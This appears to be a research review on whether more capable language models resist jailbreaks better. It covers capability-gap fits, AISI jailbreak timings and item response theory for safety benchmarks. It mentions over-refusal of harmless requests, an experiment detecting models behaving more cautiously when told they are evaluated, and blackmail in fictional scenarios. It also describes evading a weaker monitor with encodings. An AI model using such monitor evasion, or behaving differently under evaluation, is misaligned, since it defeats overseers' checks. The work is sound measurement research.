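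Panfilov and colleagues take the attacker's and target's positions from MMLU-Pro, which contains no attacks, whereas an item response analysis would estimate them from the table of attack results. Using MMLU-Pro gives them a scale with a fixed zero and unit, and lets them make predictions about a model that nobody has attacked yet. However, it places a weak model with thorough safety training too low, and the fit has to correct for this with an unusually negative b. An item response model would place the same model high on the robustness scale because it resists attacks.

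Each target has its own k and b, so the line for one target gives no evidence about how the target's capability affects attack success. Only the attackers' capability varies within a fit. Suppose a target scores 0.50 on MMLU-Pro and its results fit k = 1.73 and b = −2. If its score had been 0.73, one logit higher, the same results would fit equally well with the same k and b = −0.27. Evidence about the effect of target capability has to come from comparing targets.

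Forecasts of how a human will fare against increasingly capable targets apply a slope estimated from differences between attackers to differences between targets, and the two slopes may not be equal. The forecasts also depend on b staying the same in future models, although developers can lower it with more safety training. A drop in b of about 2.1 would reduce attack success as much as raising the target's score from 0.85 to 0.95.

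With 50 behaviours, an ASR near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The logit is infinite when an attacker succeeds on all of the behaviours or none, so attacker-target pairs with those results need adjustment before they can be included in the fit. The fits are also weaker for frontier reasoning models, which are the targets most like the models a forecast would cover.

### The early Llama models

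Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success fell as the target's capability rose. A straight line fit the data closely, accounting for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83). The fit excludes four early Llama models, which resisted attacks better than their capability would predict.

Excluding four models out of 29 can change R² substantially. If, to use invented figures, the four were 1.5 standard deviations less capable than the average of the others and attacks on them succeeded one standard deviation less often, including them would cut R² from 0.83 to about 0.33.

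There is a reasonable case for leaving out the four exceptions. Meta trained its early Llama chat models to refuse very readily, and a few unusual models could obscure the typical relationship between capability and robustness. But the exceptions are also the study's clearest sign that a developer can make a weak model hard to jailbreak. If safety training can move four models that far from the line, differences in safety training may also have helped produce the line, since newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training.

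### Persuasion tests only the falling side

Almost any chat model can understand a persuasive request in plain English, so the only factor in the two-step formula that varies is the second, the probability that a target answers a request it has understood.

The capability-gap formula is the same as that second factor. Let s be the capability at which the target refuses half the time. For an attacker scoring 0.898, the median fit puts s at about 0.85. A better attacker has a higher s, which moves the curve to the right, but for any given attacker the curve only falls as the target becomes more capable.

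Suppose the same attacker also encoded its requests, and a target at 0.80 could read half of them. If the chance of reading them rose as steeply with capability as the chance of refusing them, success would peak at about 33% for a target near 0.825 and be lower for weaker and stronger targets. Panfilov and colleagues' results are good evidence about persuasion, but they don't show what happens when the disguise is hard to read.

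### A much weaker relationship among frontier models

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was only 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31. The report concluded that more capable models do not reliably have stronger safeguards.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyzes attacks from a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. It reports a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and vulnerability, but finds that the relationship is inconsistent across individual models. GPT-4.5, for example, was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and better on capability tests, but not proportionally more robust. The relationship between robustness and release date was similar.

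Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the AISI team's work, describes the same data as a positive trend in which more capable models "tend to be a bit better". These accounts all describe a weak tendency for more capable models to be safer, although their wording seems to conflict. The data don't establish how strong this tendency is. The competition covered 22 models, and if AISI's comparison used all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.13 to 0.65, which is compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one.

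### Forty times the effort in six months

AISI also measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological weapons. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

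The ratio probably overstates the change. For the first system, the testers exploited a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes leaves out the time someone else spent finding it. For the second, they had to develop a new attack. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". Still, the public attacks that worked on the first system were not enough to break the second.

AISI attributes the change to targeted investment by developers. Some trained their models to reason about safety rules, some added separate classifiers to detect harmful conversations, and some worked harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Comparing an older system with a newer one cannot prove this explanation, because the newer one may also have been more capable.

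Tests on a single model are more convincing because they hold general capability constant. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference. The protection for biology was stronger. AISI notes that some categories are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses, so the difference may reflect the kind of request as well as the money and effort spent on defending against it. Davies also found that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

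The target of an attack can include more than one model. When AISI attacks a commercial product, it often attacks a chat model together with separate classifiers that monitor it. A more capable chat model can make the whole system easier to attack. AISI gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or encoding that the chat model understands but a weaker monitor does not. Improving only the chat model widens this gap in comprehension. This corresponds to the rising side of the two-step curve, except that the attack succeeds because the monitor cannot read the message rather than because safety training is missing.

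### Safety tests that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from capability. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. Their capability score was the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A positive figure in the table means that more capable models tended to look safer.

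| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

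The average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 0.68, so the first three benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability tests usually correlate with each other. A developer could improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

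Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour need not. To resist a jailbreak, a target has to recognise that a request is harmful, which depends partly on knowledge, and then refuse it. A jailbreak benchmark could therefore correlate strongly with capability or hardly at all, depending on whether the models tested fail to recognise harmful requests or fail to refuse them. Ren and colleagues warn against settling such questions by argument, and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

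How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. Ren and colleagues examined two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, much as an attack success rate can reflect both whether a model refuses and whether it understands the prompt.

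### How both results could be right

Panfilov and colleagues had language models attack chat models using persuasion, with a fixed number of tries. AISI's comparison used a selection of attacks that people had written against agents, and raw scores on a different capability test. The two R² values therefore describe different outcomes, and neither is a corrected version of the other.

The range of models also differed. R² falls when the models in a sample are more alike in capability, even if the underlying slope and the scatter around it are unchanged. An R² of 0.83 would fall to 0.35 if the spread in capability were a third as large, and to 0.097 if it were about a seventh as large. The competition concentrated on frontier models, so a narrower range probably explains some of the difference, but it seems unlikely that the range was seven times narrower.

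Safety effort can account for more of it. Write c for a model's capability and e for the effort its developer has put into safety, and suppose that

logit(ASR) = constant − f × c − g × e.

If safety effort e rises by h units on average for each unit of capability c, a line fitted to capability alone has a slope of −(f + g × h). With f = 0.2, g = 1 and h = 0.8, the slope is −1, and four fifths of it comes from safety effort. In a second group of models, where effort is unrelated to capability, the slope is only −0.2, and differences in effort scatter the points around the line and lower R².

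Something like this may explain why the two studies differ. In a sample that runs from early small models to recent large ones, capability and safety effort will tend to rise together. Among frontier models released at about the same time, safety effort depends more on each company's priorities, as AISI's attack times suggest. The early Llama models would weaken the connection between capability and safety effort in the first sample, and Panfilov and colleagues exclude them from their closest fit.

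Researchers could measure f and g separately with two kinds of experiment. They could compare models of different capability that had the same safety training, as the comparison of Qwen2.5 chat models by size does if Alibaba trained them all alike. They could also attack one model with and without a safeguard. Davies's comparison of request categories is close to this second design and shows a large effect of safeguards at a fixed level of capability. No AISI result measures the effect of capability with safeguards held fixed.

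A weak correlation could also hide a peak. AISI's R² comes from a straight-line comparison, and the earlier example of five models showed that a perfectly regular rise and fall can produce a correlation of zero. A peak is plausible for agents, since attack success could rise with skill among agents too weak to carry out an attack, like those in the AgentDojo tests, and fall among strong ones that have learned to refuse. Rank correlations, such as those used by Ren and colleagues, can also miss a peak. Ren and colleagues treat a low correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures something distinct from capability, but a benchmark that depended entirely on capability could have a correlation of zero if its scores peaked in the middle of the sample.

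An R² of 0.097 is just as consistent with capability hardly mattering. An analyst could look for a peak by adding a squared capability term to the fit, but the result would be unclear with 22 models whose safeguards differ so much.

### The forecast for human attackers

If the median fit holds for future models, people will gradually lose the ability to jailbreak models by persuasion. A human at 0.898 would succeed on about half of harmful behaviours against a target at 0.85, but on only about one in nine against a target at 0.95. The first version of the paper was titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The published version replaces "laws" with "trends", which suits this kind of extrapolation better.

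The human score is the least reliable number in this prediction. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", which introduced the original, easier MMLU, estimates expert accuracy at the same 89.8%, based partly on the results of top candidates in professional exams. That figure describes a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field, and a single person would score far lower on such a broad test. With a human score of 0.80, the predicted success rates drop from 49% and 11% to 20% and 3%. But knowing less law or chemistry than a panel of experts does not make someone a worse manipulator, so the lower predictions are no more trustworthy. Skilled attackers also vary widely, as the human testers in the African language study did.

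In a report covering models released up to October 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. This is compatible with the forecast of a sharp fall in success within 25 tries, because AISI's experts could keep going for hours. If tries were independent, a success rate of 11% over 25 tries would mean about 0.45% per try, and the same attacker would succeed on 68% of behaviours with 250 tries. The real figure would probably be lower, because some requests are much harder than others and may never succeed.

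The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is in the direction that Panfilov and colleagues predict, but it offers them little support, because the same kind of expert needed only about 10 minutes to jailbreak a well-defended model on less protected topics. If capability alone had made a target too hard for humans to jailbreak, the difficulty should not have depended so heavily on the subject of the request.

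The forecast also assumes that human skill stays constant. Davies says that AISI's attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue. People can use AI models to help them attack. In the formula, someone who hands the attack to a capable model is assigned that model's score, so the gap stops widening if the available attackers improve as fast as the targets.

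MMLU-Pro may stop being useful before the forecast can be tested at the top of its range. If 3% of the answers in its key were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score about 0.97, and the predicted success rate for a human attacker could never fall below 5%, however capable later models became. Small differences between scores near that limit would also be large on the logit scale.

AISI's figures end too early to show what happens with the models of late 2026. They also measure effort in expert hours, so they are poorly suited to checking a formula based on 25 tries. A direct test would have people try to elicit the same 50 behaviours from current models, with the same limit on tries. The median fit predicts that they would succeed on about 30% of the behaviours against a target that scores 0.90 on MMLU-Pro.

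## What a latent safety score measures across 192 models

The capability-gap formula places models on a scale based on a knowledge test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) instead estimates models' positions from their responses to safety tests. The researchers tested 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, on 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. Each model replied once to each item, and each benchmark's own judge scored the replies. After the researchers dropped unanswered items and those on which every model got the same score, 5,067 remained. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, so each chat model could have up to eight values of θ.

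### Three factors

The researchers used factor analysis to find out how many different things the eight scores measure. This method uses the correlations between tests to identify a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could produce them. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on four others, a single factor may explain all five results.

Among the 134 models with a valid score on every item, one factor explained 47% of the variation in θ, two explained 69%, and three 77%. The researchers chose three factors and named them after the benchmarks in each group.

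| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
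| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

The number of factors is less certain than the 77% suggests. When the researchers estimated the dimensions directly from individual items, adding a second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out models. A third improved them less than half as much, and a fourth added little. The researchers conclude firmly only that there are at least two dimensions.

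The factor names are also tentative. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests, yet it falls under truthfulness, which has a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness. Each factor also has its own kind of judge. Every benchmark under refusal strictness uses a language model, both under contextual harm use a search for set phrases, and both under truthfulness use other automatic scorers. The factors may therefore be separate partly because their judges make different errors. Scoring all the replies again with one judge would test this.

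### How wide refusal raises a safety score

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 between their θ values. Models that refuse more harmful requests on these benchmarks also tend to refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Both benchmarks' θ values correlate with those from OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. Squared, these correlations show that a model's θ on harmful requests accounts for 45% to 59% of the variation in its θ on harmless ones.

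A high θ could therefore reflect good recognition of harm, a general readiness to refuse, or both. Robustness does not necessarily require needless refusals, though. A correlation of −0.7 is compatible with some models distinguishing harmful from harmless requests well, and Tülu 3's later training sharply reduced needless refusals while losing few necessary ones.

A simple average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard does not solve the problem, because a model that refuses everything scores 67%, the same as one that handles two thirds of the requests on each test correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the average became much easier to estimate when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that needless refusals raised the score. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. However, the reversed average measures precisely how strict a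 model is, but not whether it refuses the right requests.

Tests that ask models to judge safety can have the same flaw. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 on the benchmark's main score. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

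One remedy is a response model in which a trait can be too high as well as too low. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives each item a lower and an upper limit, and success is likely only when the model's trait lies between them. In its example, the model chooses between a red and a blue pot of money. If the blue pot holds one dollar more, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $100 more, only a strong preference does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) says that the earlier work covered four traits, including risk aversion and introversion, but not refusal. For refusal, a harmful request would set a minimum strictness and a harmless one would set a maximum. Two equally strict models could still differ in how well they recognise harm, so a full account needs a second trait.

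### Why another test found one dimension

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety in ten languages, reached an apparently different conclusion. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the scores lies along one dimension. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and the researchers took a ratio above 3 as support for using a single θ.

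Whether one dimension dominates can depend on the choice of tests. Suppose two tests of harmful requests have a correlation of 0.8. Their eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9, so one dimension dominates. If we add two truthfulness tests that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with the first two, the two largest eigenvalues are both 1.8, a ratio of 1, even though the models have not changed. Zhang and colleagues used only requests that were meant to be harmful, while the eight benchmarks also cover truthfulness and harmless requests.

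Just adding harmless requests to the test might not reveal a second dimension. If models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, scores on the two kinds of request lie on the same dimension with opposite signs. A test can therefore have a single dominant dimension and still measure mostly how readily models refuse.

The strength of the first dimension also depends on which models are included. Grok's configurations gave unsafe replies up to 28.1% of the time, compared with at most 11.8% in the other families. Including a group that is less safe in nearly every category makes scores more correlated across categories, which strengthens the first dimension.

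On a second set of requests, Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of only 3.31. Those requests included attacks such as goal hijacking, so they may have measured more than one trait. The researchers also ran this set once instead of ten times, so random variation in replies may have lowered the ratio. In their simulations with one true dimension, the first component captured 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt and 73% with ten.

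### Shorter and adaptive tests

Item response models can reduce the number of items a test needs. The information that an item gives about a model is

I(θ) = a² · P(safe) · (1 − P(safe)).

An item with a = 2 gives 1 unit of information about a model whose θ equals the item's difficulty, but 0.07 about a model two units above or below it. An item with a = 0.5 gives 0.06 about a model at its difficulty. An adaptive test estimates θ after each reply, then picks the unused item that gives the most information at that estimate.

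Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the item parameters to the rest, and checked whether a short adaptive test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed for a rank correlation of about 0.90, and the correlation achieved by the same number of randomly chosen items.

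| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items | Adaptive correlation | Random correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using the same selected items for every model reduced the amount of testing by between 80% and 99.8% on the benchmarks where it worked. But random selection was as good on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. Only 19 models were available in each round to calibrate SafetyBench's items, which may have been too few to find the informative ones.

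Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got similar results with more models. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

Testing 20 attacks on 100 requests with ten tries each takes 20,000 replies per model. An adaptive test could need far fewer by starting with an attack of medium strength, moving to stronger ones if the model resists, and skipping those that would add little information. But encoded attacks could distort the results. A model that cannot read an encoding gives a "safe" response, so its estimated θ rises and the test moves on to harder attacks. If those use more obscure encodings, the model cannot read them either, and θ rises again. Checking first whether the model can decode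 harmless messages would prevent this.

A short test is also better at ranking models than at ruling out rare failures. If a model resists ten randomly chosen attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

### Whether an attack keeps its difficulty on new models

An adaptive test relies on item difficulties estimated from earlier models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that future models will need their own calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues also say that item parameters are specific to the models tested, not intrinsic to the items. Both groups chose their held-out models at random, so many probably had close relatives among the calibration models. Alibaba's Qwen family, for example, accounts for 36 of the 192 models. Calibrating on older models and testing on newer ones would be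 a harder and more relevant check.

A jailbreak's difficulty can differ even between models trained in the same way. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three base models with 1 billion parameters for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders, producing 150 models. Each model replied 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful requests in jailbreak form, and the researchers calculated how often it failed to refuse each one. They then compared these rates between pairs of models, correcting for noise from the limited number of replies.

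| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dataset and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Dataset only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run therefore matters much more than sharing a dataset. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from the same seed, the resulting models had a correlation of only 0.844 with each other and with the original, apparently because of tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations.

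The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data shows that much of a prompt's difficulty is common to them, although the paper's title emphasises the differences. If a model's weakness to a prompt is the sum of independent parts with the same variances for every model, the correlations imply that about 78% of the variation between prompts is common to all the models, 3% comes from the dataset, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the order of the safety examples. Giving each prompt a single difficulty score is a useful approximation for these models, but probably a poorer one for commercial models, which differ in size, design and safety training.

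Even modest differences between models can change which attack looks strongest. Among 91 attack templates, the most successful one on a given model was also the most successful on another model from the same pretraining run in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a different run about a quarter of the time. Each template's rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts, so small leads could easily reverse by chance, but leads of 10 to 20 points reversed only 2.2% of the time between models from the same run.

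Average robustness varied between runs too. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons reversed the order given by the average of all six models. A small difference between one weaker and one stronger model can therefore be due to chance variation in training, which makes a shallow peak across a few model sizes even harder to establish.

The study has two main limits. First, its judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while an audit suggested 27.8%. Human labels on four models did, however, also show closer agreement within a pretraining run. Second, the study found the same pattern at 150 and 300 million parameters but did not compare models of very different capability, so it did not test whether an encoding's difficulty changes as models learn to read it.

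Dhar and colleagues analysed translated capability tests and found that changing the language shifted question difficulty by an average of 1.14 units in mathematics and 1.50 in general knowledge. Across both tests, this changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

### Response patterns that one scale cannot explain

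A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its θ. For a model whose responses x are 1 when safe and 0 when unsafe, the usual version starts from

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where P is the predicted probability of a safe response. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A very negative l_z means that the pattern is unlikely.

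Suppose that models at θ = 0 have a 90% chance of resisting each of five weak attacks and a 10% chance of resisting each of five strong ones. One model resists all the weak attacks and fails against all the strong ones. Another does the reverse. Both give five safe responses, so a one-parameter item response model assigns both θ = 0. But the person-fit statistic l_z is 1.1 for the first and −9.5 for the second. A weak model could produce the second pattern if the strong attacks used encodings it could not read, so person fit could help find models that only look safe.

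Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, which here means behaving more cautiously during a test than in ordinary use. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and ran them on 196 HarmBench items. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 90% of runs in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched it on. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the caution applied to every item.

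That last result shows a serious weakness for jailbreak research. A model that refuses everything has a perfectly consistent response pattern, so l_z does not flag it. Comparing θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, but this comparison cannot detect a model that has always refused too much. Person fit is also measured relative to the calibration panel, so if most weak models in the panel fail to read an encoding, their pattern may count as normal.

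Models with similar θ can also have different weaknesses. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 were too close on every benchmark for a 40-item test to separate, yet the models in a typical pair among these 41 scored differently on 1,052 items. Some of these differences are noise, because repeating the tests changed a model's own scores on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If the other benchmarks were as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for about 320 of the differences.

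### Small panels and other objections

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 18,000 combinations of test conditions based on six AI benchmarks. Standard estimation methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, and methods that scale better could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the models were few or unevenly spread in ability. Zhang and colleagues used variational inference, one of the four methods in the simulations, on data from 16 models, four of which clustered at the unsafe end.

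Even much larger panels can give unstable results. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other, because selecting the highest estimates favors those inflated by chance. A prior that discouraged extreme values raised the figure to 68%. That prior allows only positive discriminations, as does the model that Spagliardi and colleagues fitted, so neither analysis could represent an attack that works better on models with a higher θ.

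*Position* (2025), which calls for AI evaluations to state their theory of capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different values of θ if they fail on different items. In the two-parameter model, each safe response counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, *a*, so failing an item with *a* = 2 counts four times as much as failing one with *a* = 0.5. This weighting may be sensible for capability tests, but it is harder to defend for safety tests, because an item's discrimination need not reflect how much harm an unsafe answer could do.

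Using probabilities as well as yes-or-no results could ease the shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu fitted one item response model to both kinds of data. In their simulations, which started with yes-or-no results from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 more models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding yes-or-no results from another 100. But both kinds of data have to measure the same thing, and on MMLU, models tended to get a higher θ from their chosen answers than from the probabilities they gave to the correct options.

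In a jailbreak test, an analyst could measure safety by the share of safe replies across repeated tries. The probability that a reply starts with a refusal would take less compute to obtain but would be less suitable, since a model may begin by complying and then refuse. For reasoning models, that probability would also be of little use if measured before the model finished reasoning.

### Regressing safety on capability

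No study appears to have regressed an IRT safety score on a separate measure of capability. The closest study, by Wang and colleagues, used ordinary scores and rank correlations. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, and jailbreak safety with 50 forbidden requests in three attack templates. The correlation was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41.

Both figures are imprecise. Treating the models as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about −0.4 to 0.5 for the smaller group and 0 to 0.6 for the larger, though models from the same developer are not fully independent. The larger group also includes the smaller one, and the researchers planned the extension after seeing the first results. Small groups can easily mislead. In the same work, two other safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across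 18 models.

The relationship also depended on how safety was measured. More capable models tended to be better at judging agents' actions on R-Judge, with a correlation of 0.71 between MMLU and balanced accuracy. But they tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, where the correlation with capability was −0.44. On AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the relatively weak Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models. The score does not separate refusal from failure at the task, so Llama's result may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

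The responses Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released would allow a more precise analysis. With 134 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.09, compared with about 0.24 for 21 models. An analyst could regress refusal strictness and willingness to answer harmless requests separately on capability. However, most of the harmful requests in the eight benchmarks are direct and in plain English, so the results would show little of the rising side of the two-step curve.
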